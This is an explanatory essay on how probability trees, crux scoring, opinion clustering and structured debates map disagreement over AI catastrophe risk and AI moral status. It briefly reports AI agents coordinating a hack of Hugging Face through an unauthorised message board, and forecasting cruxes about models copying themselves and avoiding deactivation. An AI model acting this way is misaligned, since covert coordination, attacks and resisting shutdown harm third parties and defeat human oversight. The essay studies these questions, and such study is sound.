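Users enter how likely each branch is and how likely the catastrophe would be in that branch. The total is the sum of one product for each branch:

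P(catastrophe) = Σ P(branch) × P(catastrophe, given that branch)

Here are invented numbers for Ana and Carla, using only the first two branching points:

| Branch | Ana: chance of branch | Ana: risk within it | Carla: chance of branch | Carla: risk within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't raise the danger | 20% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Danger from several AIs | 44% | 10% | 48% | 15% |
| Danger from a single dominant AI | 36% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
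| Total risk | | 13.6% | | 20.4% |

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the total would change if Ana changed one number slightly, which is the derivative of the total with respect to that number. The derivative for the risk within a branch is the chance of that branch, so each extra point of risk from several AIs adds 0.44 points to Ana's total. Changing the chance of a branch can matter much less. If Ana became ten points more confident that AI raises the danger, and kept the split between one AI and several, the total would rise by only 0.45 points, because her average risk is 14.5% in worlds where AI raises the danger and 10% in the others.

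Crux analysis compares two people by copying one person's number into the other's tree. If Carla persuades Ana that the risk from several AIs is 15% instead of 10%, Ana's total rises by 5 × 0.44 = 2.2 points. If Ana persuades Carla of the lower figure, Carla's total falls by 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 points. Either change narrows the initial 6.8-point gap between their totals. Herrington and colleagues use the same two shifts as their example.

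Agreeing on one estimate can also widen the gap between two people's totals. Carla is more worried than Ana overall but less worried about catastrophes in worlds where AI doesn't raise the danger. If Ana accepts Carla's 2% for those worlds, Ana's total falls by 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 points, to 12%, and the gap grows to 8.4 points. A convener who measured only this gap would count the conversation as a failure, even though Ana and Carla now agree about more.

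The biggest crux in this example is the risk from a single dominant AI. If Ana adopted Carla's estimate of 40%, the gap would shrink to 0.4 points. The tool can therefore quickly identify which number they need to discuss, but it can't explain why Carla's estimate is twice Ana's.

Users can also enter ranges instead of single numbers. In one mode, the software calculates the lowest and highest possible totals. In the other, which the team usually recommends, it treats the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a simulation. The accuracy of the result still depends on the user's ranges.

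The tree also comes with preset worldviews of prominent people, which an AI generated from their public statements and which they haven't endorsed. Someone who compares their own tree with a preset might find a "crux" in a number that the public figure never gave and would reject. The presets are best used to learn how the tool works.

### What the tree leaves out

Several readers complained in the comments that the tree omits the questions they care about most. One listed how fast AI capabilities will take off, whether current methods for making AI safe will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk of extinction seriously. The same reader accepted that too many questions would make the tree unwieldy. Another said that the last two branching points seemed irrelevant to forecasting, and that the most important questions were whether countries would agree to a strong ban and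 how hard it is to make AI safe.

The team replied that users could handle timelines by changing the period. That only partly answers the complaint, because a 30-year period can contain either a slow rise in AI capabilities or a sudden jump in its last year. They answered the charge that an AI's internal model is irrelevant by saying that "AI" includes old programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that systems with some idea of what they are doing pose a different kind of danger. They also conceded that shared structures in general will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

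That concession seems right, and better branches would not entirely solve the problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and concerned forecasters had largely different cruxes. A tree that everyone accepts may have to leave out the causes people disagree about. A chain like Carlsmith's includes those causes, but people such as Soares would divide the question differently.

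One member of the Camp team made a more basic criticism in *are we locked into p(doom)*. The essay describes a version of the tree that started from "Dangerous AI occurs" and grew to over a dozen nodes. It argues that many of these nodes depended on definitions the team hadn't settled, such as what counts as a goal or whether indifference counts as misalignment. If Ana says 20% and Carla says 60% for "the AI is misaligned", they may expect the same events but define "misaligned" differently.

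The essay proposes another tree, which starts from the environment instead of the AI. It multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that they worsen faster than society can correct them. The third covers the response of governments and other institutions, which the published tree leaves out. But few people would doubt that dangerous conditions can change, and the essay counts recommendation algorithms as already harmful. That makes the first two factors close to certain and leaves nearly all the disagreement in the third, which the tree doesn't break down further.

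Maps like these may be more useful to the people who make them than as a common reference. Herrington and colleagues say they had hardly thought about otherwise well-behaved AIs causing catastrophe by mistake until they drew the branches, and now consider it much more likely. A LessWrong user made a simpler map to help two people find where to start talking. Each person gives a score from 0 to 100 to five areas, including how much control people have over AI and how well humans coordinate. The user preferred scores to probabilities because, in conversation, probabilities led many people to focus on the mathematics rather than on what they believed.

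### Do people fall into two camps?

Opinion clustering, by contrast, doesn't require people to agree on a structure for the argument. Another LessWrong user set up a Polis poll on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The poll dates from about 2022, as one statement refers to PaLM, a Google language model that was still current then.

Polis found two large groups of voters, who differed mainly on whether AGI was more likely than not before 2040. The group that thought it was also agreed that testing new models in secure sandboxes was a near-term priority, and the other group agreed that the chance of an AI takeover was below 15%. Most voters in the poll disagreed that AGI was more likely than not before 2030.

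The user's summary doesn't include the number of voters, so how much a few more votes might have changed the result cannot be known from it. According to the summary, the groups shifted with every answer, and Polis briefly showed five before returning to two, the lowest number it can report. This is good evidence against treating the two groups as fixed camps. The votes on the 2040 statement are still informative because they don't depend on the grouping.

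*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also reports two viewpoints, from a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety. The first is that AI is a controllable tool, and the second is that it is an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

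Field's clusters group beliefs, not people. The analysis links two statements if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people must hold a mixture of views. In the survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both, although the statements belong to opposite viewpoints.

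The choice of statements probably also helped produce the two viewpoints. Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews and turned the nine most common into statements, so most of them concern whether the danger is real. A survey with as many statements about who should control AI, or whether companies should release their models openly, might have divided the same people along other lines. Agreement that some AIs may have moral status had a correlation of 0.33 with expecting self-preservation drives, well above the survey's cut-off, although Field treats the moral status statement as largely separate from the usual divide.

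Some of the divide is real, at least between professions. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme. A small group with such distinct views can create correlations across the whole sample even if everyone else's opinions are only loosely connected. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply, so people with strong views may also be overrepresented.

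Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because people who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar means, such as self-preservation) were more likely to reject the claim that risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field had participants read a short article, in most cases a warning about technology, and found no clear change in their views. One article is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that learning the arguments would be enough to persuade sceptics.

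Other researchers have counted different numbers of camps. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort views by the expected pace of progress and whether people can keep advanced AI under control, among other questions. They add that the boundaries are sometimes porous and that many experts hedge between doctrines. *AI discourse analyzed* describes using AI to summarise the views of about 740 social media accounts from their posts and sort them into five main groups. These groupings could all be useful, since each helps with a different question, but none of them shows how many camps there really are.

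The wording of statements can matter as much as their topics. In 2026, CaML, an alignment research group, ran community polls on alignment controversies that asked people for their percentage confidence in each position. In the second round, a panel of 15 researchers answered before the public did, and CaML promised a report comparing the two groups' answers. No results seem to have appeared yet.

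One reader declined to take part because their answers to many of the questions could have gone from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant. For the claim that benchmarks will become useless, the reader wanted to know whether this meant 90% or 99.9% of them, and how useless they had to be. Someone else reported changing an answer considerably after a comment revealed what the organisers had meant. A member of CaML accepted the concern but said that more precise questions might be less accessible. CaML invites written comments, which can show when two people who gave the same percentage interpreted the question differently.

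A convener could test whether the camps are stable by collecting a large pool of statements from both sceptics and people worried about AI risk, then splitting it at random into two halves. The same participants would vote on one half, and on the other some months later. If most of them were grouped with the same people both times, the camps would not be merely a product of which statements they voted on.

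## Do experts who disagree about AI risk converge after long structured debate?

Twenty-two people who disagreed strongly about AI risk debated it for eight weeks in spring 2023, and their forecasts hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised the debate to find out why a larger tournament the year before had failed to bring participants' views closer.

### The 2022 tournament

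The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

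They disagreed less about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. (AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.)

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. The follow-up gave people far more time on this one subject.

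### Eight weeks on one question

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, FRI chose 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

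Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Participants also argued on a private forum, and most sceptics questioned outside AI risk experts in three further sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

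The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
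| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take the risk seriously.

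Another participant went from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI might take over without killing everyone. This brought their forecast closer to the sceptics' without making them much more optimistic. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring but didn't debate, so we can't tell how far the forecasts would have moved without the debate. Judging by the reasons participants gave, the debate accounts for only a small part of the change.

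### How to score a crux

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened.

Value of information measures how much a person can expect to learn about the main question from finding out whether the crux event happened. Unlike the crux analysis in the "doom debate" tree, it takes into account how likely the event is. If p is today's forecast of catastrophe, c is the chance of the crux event, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts if it does and doesn't happen, then

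value of information = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), using base-10 logarithms. D is the improvement in a standard accuracy score that someone would expect from replacing forecast p with forecast q, if q is right.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a crux event at 20%. That person's risk forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

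| Outcome | Chance | New forecast | D | Chance × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.0536 | 0.0107 |
| Event doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Total | | | | 0.0127 |

The maximum value for this person is 0.244, the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The crux is worth about 5% of that, which is typical of the concerned participants' own best cruxes. The median sceptic's best crux was worth nearly 10% of a much smaller maximum.

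The two possible forecasts average to the original one, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The same arithmetic limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they know whether the crux event happened. FRI measures the disagreement between forecasts a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a), then subtracts the disagreement expected after the outcome is known from the disagreement today. If the result is positive, the two forecasts should converge, and if it is negative, they should move apart.

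### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Some version of this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and no other crux was best for more than seven.

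The headline result comes from a pair given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake was sceptical of AI risk and Yael was concerned about it. Blake gave a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

| | Combined chance | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
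| Evaluators find the abilities | 22.2% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| They don't | 77.8% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, about 1 point less than today. On FRI's logarithmic scale, disagreement falls by 5.35%. (FRI also gives the reduction as 1.2 points, apparently by applying that percentage to the original gap.)

If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's risk estimate would rise much more than Blake's, leaving them further apart in percentage points. They can expect to converge only because the finding is unlikely and Yael would become less worried without it. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a positive finding only a 1% chance.

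Other cruxes mattered to one group and not the other:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
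| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

The most informative crux for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. FRI's researchers think participants would mainly treat such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. The most divisive crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. They probably won't, and the concerned group would then become more worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question wouldn't change their own estimates at all.

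With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance. When FRI repeatedly resampled the participants, the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

FRI considered whether the groups had misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case largely as the other group did. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for lower risk. Most participants were also satisfied with the other group, though three of the 11 concerned participants were not.

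This is reasonable evidence that the two groups weren't simply misunderstanding each other. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Commenters also disagreed about what it shows that the sceptics barely changed their views. One thought that if an argument fails to persuade careful forecasters after many hours, its supporters should trust it less. Others replied that FRI had chosen these people for their scepticism, and that superforecasters earn their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months. The first commenter answered that the tournament's superforecasters, whom FRI had not chosen for scepticism, had barely changed their views either. That reply has some force, but the concerned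 group also heard the best objections for weeks, and few of its members said the sceptics' arguments had changed their minds.

The second possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They often did, but no single crux explained more than about 5–10% of the disagreement. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before AI systems go into use. FRI didn't ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together, so near-term developments could matter more than these figures suggest.

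Different expectations about the longer term explain more of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and society to hold back some powerful systems.

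FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years and the sceptics see a 30% chance. The sceptics' first three rows add up to almost 40% instead, which is possible because medians needn't add up. 80,000 Hours, in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over this period.

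The agreement is of limited use for deciding what to do now, because the groups expect the danger in different centuries. Their forecasts for the period before 2100 still differ by a factor of nearly five. Widening the definition of the danger also closes only part of the gap. For an event that kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Participants may find it easier to agree on policy. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response. Participants might therefore agree on precautions while still disagreeing about the probability, though the project didn't ask them to draft any.

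FRI's last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the world in general. Sceptics tended to assume that change is slow and that extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong. Concerned participants often assumed that survival would require a long chain of things to go right, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted real examples of dangerous behaviour.

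This fits what participants wrote, but the project covered only AI. A commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that the difference is general only if the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If it doesn't, its members may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, so the concerned group may have needed longer arguments whatever its usual habits. Repeating the exercise with the same people on another topic could help decide between these explanations.

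### Did the definitions miss the main worry?

One commenter estimated that FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover. An AI could seize control of nearly all the world's resources while the economy grew and millions of people survived. The forecasting question would then resolve as "no catastrophe", even though humanity had lost control of its future.

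FRI replied that it had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The high forecasts in the concerned group suggest that the definition captured much of what those participants feared. But the person who dropped from 65% to 55% shows that a forecast could also fall because someone expected a different kind of disaster, rather than a lower risk of one.

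The displacement question has the opposite problem, because a future in which people happily defer to AI advisers that serve them well could count as displacement. FRI acknowledged that this question was "highly imperfect".

Even the best crux is ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked what "avoiding deactivation" meant. It could mean renting servers from several companies so that one copy can replace another, or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Two people could agree on a forecast while imagining very different abilities.

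The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

The answers to some of FRI's questions would change few minds. One question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A panel of experts would judge whether AI had supplied the key pieces. The sceptics put the chance of this at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 10%. Neither group expected the result to change its estimates of AI risk much. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI succeeded and 23.75% if it didn't, while the sceptics' median was 0.12% if it succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't.

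The METR crux matters more, but its status is hard to judge. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, but their aim was to understand the agents' behaviour, whereas the crux requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. The coordinated attack doesn't by itself show that the agents could copy themselves or survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

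According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, METR seems to have judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not adapt to systematic shutdown once people had discovered them. Another automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, describes METR as giving lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat. If evaluators stop testing for the exact combination of abilities in the question, the question could resolve negatively even if AI systems acquire them.

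The attack is more directly relevant to another of the sceptics' top cruxes, which is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had sought power and had cost at least $10 million. FRI's list of qualifying behaviour includes autonomous hacking, but the developer would also have to try to disable the system itself, and stopping a single run might not count. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance, and would have doubled their forecast of catastrophe to 0.2% if it happened.

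In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. That one reaction doesn't show whether FRI's sceptics have become more worried.

Sceptics have a reason to reconsider how fast they expect AI to progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that the tournament's superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred. The guide, a secondary source, says the experts also badly underestimated progress. This doesn't settle the dispute about catastrophe, because someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that advanced AI will be controllable.

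The participants' answers from 2023 are also a poor guide to how they would react now. Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet several lowered them within weeks because of the political response to GPT-4. When asked what the risk would be if two AI-caused disasters happened, the concerned group gave a median of 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. To find out whether recent events have brought the two groups closer, researchers would have to ask the same 22 people the original question again and ask why any answers had changed.

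## What can the tools do with the question of AI moral status?

Deliberation tools can show which parts of the question of AI moral status people disagree about, and may help them find rules they can all accept while they still disagree. Forecasters who disagree about AI risk can name events that would change their estimates. This is harder with moral status, because two people can watch a chatbot do the same thing and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

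### How divided are AI researchers and the public?

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. By subjective experience they meant perceiving and feeling things, such as pleasure or pain, from a point of view of one's own. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates:

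| Date | Researchers: median | Researchers: mean | Public: median | Public: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

For 2034, the mean estimates of researchers and the public are only about 2 points apart, but the standard deviation within each group is about 32 points. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore within the groups, and a debate that only set experts against laypeople would miss it. The groups differed more clearly on the probability that AI will never have subjective experience, which averaged 29% among researchers and 37% among the public.

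These medians are easy to misread. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* describes 25% of the researchers as expecting AI consciousness within ten years, but 25% is the probability the median researcher gave. If 49 researchers out of 100 said 0%, two said 25% and 49 said 100%, the median would still be 25%, even though almost everyone was in one of two opposed camps.

Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so interest in the topic probably had little effect on who replied. A bigger concern is that many respondents may never have thought about the question, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers given without prior thought can be unstable. They add that people may be more sceptical when the wording emphasises pleasure and pain. The survey also predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

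### Why the disagreement may last

Lucius Caviola, who co-wrote the survey, argues in *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* that we should not expect society to come to agree. One reason is that consciousness is hard to measure. Another is that AI systems can behave much like people while working very differently inside, so one side can point to the behaviour and the other to the mechanism.

People also have incentives to reach opposite conclusions. Caviola's earlier essay *AI rights will divide us* notes that companies stand to gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers and would lose that value if the workers owned themselves. People who fear an AI takeover may oppose giving AI systems more freedom. By contrast, someone with a strong emotional bond to an AI companion may be convinced it has feelings, and the companion may itself ask for protection.

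This is a prediction, and a single survey can't show whether opinions are getting closer or further apart. But the argument about incentives gives a reason to doubt that better science would end the dispute, since the owner of a million AI workers would have the same financial interest whatever the science showed.

The essay also points out that a policy the public agrees on could protect the AI systems that seem most human, whether or not those are the ones most likely to suffer. Many people care for their pets but overlook the suffering of farmed animals. They might similarly demand good treatment for the AI companions they talk to and ignore systems that work in the background.

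### Three disputes in one

The question "Does this AI system have moral status?" combines at least three disputes, over whether the system is conscious, whether consciousness is what matters morally, and what anyone should do about it.

The survey separated these to some extent by asking respondents to imagine that they were confident an AI system had subjective experience. Both groups were still largely divided on whether its welfare should be protected for its own sake. Support for protecting such systems was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. A strong majority thought such AI systems should be accountable for their actions, but support for giving them civil and political rights was low. Answering the scientific question would therefore leave much of the political dispute unresolved.

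People also disagree about the basis of moral status. Many philosophers think it requires consciousness, but some think that preferences or human-level rationality could be enough. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a commentary on a manifesto by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, warns that early debate could focus so heavily on consciousness that policymakers ignore the other possibilities. A Polis conversation would have this flaw if its seed statements were all about consciousness.

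Even people who agree on the probability of consciousness may want different policies. The median researcher said they would need to be 65% confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration, and the median member of the public said 67%. Answers varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 27 and 30 points, respectively.

Policy is also taking shape while the other two disputes continue. In *The Wrong Question*, Poibeau argues that the debate about consciousness distracts from the institutions that people are already building around AI. People describe AI systems as autonomous agents but govern them as objects they can always control. That contradiction affects who is accountable when a system causes harm, whether or not the system feels anything.

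### Putting rival theories side by side

Because experts disagree about what consciousness is, some philosophers recommend making policy without assuming any one theory is correct. They list the leading theories, ask what each requires, and spread their confidence across them. The Digital Consciousness Model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also compares rival theories.

The simplest calculation is a weighted average, like the sum in the "doom debate" tree:

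P(conscious) = Σ P(theory is right) × P(system is conscious, if that theory is right)

Here are invented numbers for Ana and Carla, who agree about the system but not about the theories:

| Consciousness requires | Ana: chance this is right | Carla: chance this is right | Chance the system is conscious if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living body | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| A certain kind of information processing | 25% | 50% | 20% |
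| Only humanlike behaviour | 5% | 20% | 90% |
| Overall chance that the system is conscious | 9.5% | 28% | |

Suppose engineers find strong evidence that the system processes information in the required way, and the 20% rises to 80%. Ana's total rises to 24.5% and Carla's to 58%. Although both accept the evidence, the gap between them grows from 18.5 points to 33.5.

The result also doesn't determine which of them would want to protect the system. If Ana thinks a 20% chance of consciousness is enough to justify precautions and Carla requires 65%, only Ana would now support them. A convener who sorted the two by their views on consciousness would predict the opposite.

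Such a model depends heavily on which theories it includes, because leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* criticizes discussions for usually considering only two views, that consciousness is biological or that the right computation is sufficient for it, and leaving out many others worth considering.

The example is also simpler than real disputes because Ana and Carla share a final column. Birch thinks the same evidence can count for AI consciousness on one set of reasonable background beliefs and against it on another. According to the commentary, this is possible in principle, but unreasonable handling of evidence is likely to be a bigger problem in practice. A model could help with both problems if people had to write down, before a test, how each result would change their numbers.

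### Agreeing on a policy but not on consciousness

Bales and Gabriel argue that society can deal well with this disagreement without resolving it. They think deliberation might produce an overlapping consensus on policy, or a compromise that gives each side something. For example, if Carla wanted to ban experiments that cause apparent distress and Ana wanted no restrictions, they might agree to allow the experiments but require researchers to justify them and publish the results.

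They think both kinds of agreement could help keep moral disagreement from turning into open conflict or leading people to drop the matter. They acknowledge that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and think it needs mutual respect and what they call "democratic hope".

In the 2024 survey, 85% of the public and 68% of researchers thought developers should start putting safeguards in place against risks and harms. They may not have been agreeing on the same thing, because the question didn't specify the risks or who faced them. Ana might want safeguards to protect lonely people from manipulative chatbots, and Carla might want them to protect the chatbots. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which concerns led people to support safeguards.

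If Ana and Carla would both accept the same safeguards, this is an overlapping consensus, but if they are imagining different ones, they have agreed only on a word. The way to find out is to ask about specific measures, and there the survey found less agreement between the two groups:

| Proposal about AI with subjective experience | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
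| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
| Governments should never regulate it | 70% disagree | 78% disagree |

Both groups clearly reject a permanent absence of regulation. That rules out one extreme but leaves open what the regulation should require.

### A real case: the ban on cruelty to Claude

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases of users being repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing are exempt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a backlash before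 the ban took effect on 12 November, including debate about whether anyone should treat software like a person.

The announcement came soon after a project called the AI Torture Chamber went viral. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) explains that the project used research on how language models represent pain to alter a small Alibaba model's internal workings. The model then wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." Ana could reasonably reply that anyone who strengthens a signal associated with pain should expect words about pain. Carla could reply that strengthening such a signal in a person might have the same effect. Anthropic's ban would not have applied to the project because it covers only the company's own models.

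SmarterArticles suggests that Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude could be meant to protect Claude, the user, or everyone else. Someone who is certain that Claude feels nothing could still support the rule because practising cruelty may affect how users treat people, or because future models may learn from records of the abuse. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention "model welfare".

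Some evidence suggests that even people who don't think AI is conscious can be uneasy about harming it. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, a summary of an interview with Caviola, describes research in which people refused to "harm" AI in economic games even though they said it wasn't conscious. But a person could refuse to harm an AI in a game and still not want a company to police how others talk to chatbots.

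Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is a good test of how far agreement could extend. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, attacked Anthropic's approach three weeks before it announced the ban. His claims bear on different parts of the dispute:

- **Whether AI is conscious:** Suleyman says it isn't, and that growing evidence suggests consciousness may arise only in living things.
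- **Whether Claude's words are evidence:** Anthropic trains Claude on a document, its constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman argues that Claude's own expressions of uncertainty therefore prove nothing.
- **Whether consciousness matters:** Suleyman calls it the foundation of ethical, legal and political systems.
- **What to do:** Suleyman thinks an AI trained to believe that it may have rights could be impossible to control.

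An argument map would help because a reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The point about training, for instance, is an undercut, so it doesn't show that Claude lacks consciousness. Many of Suleyman's opponents would agree that consciousness matters morally. The argument about control doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious, since a conscious AI could be just as dangerous.

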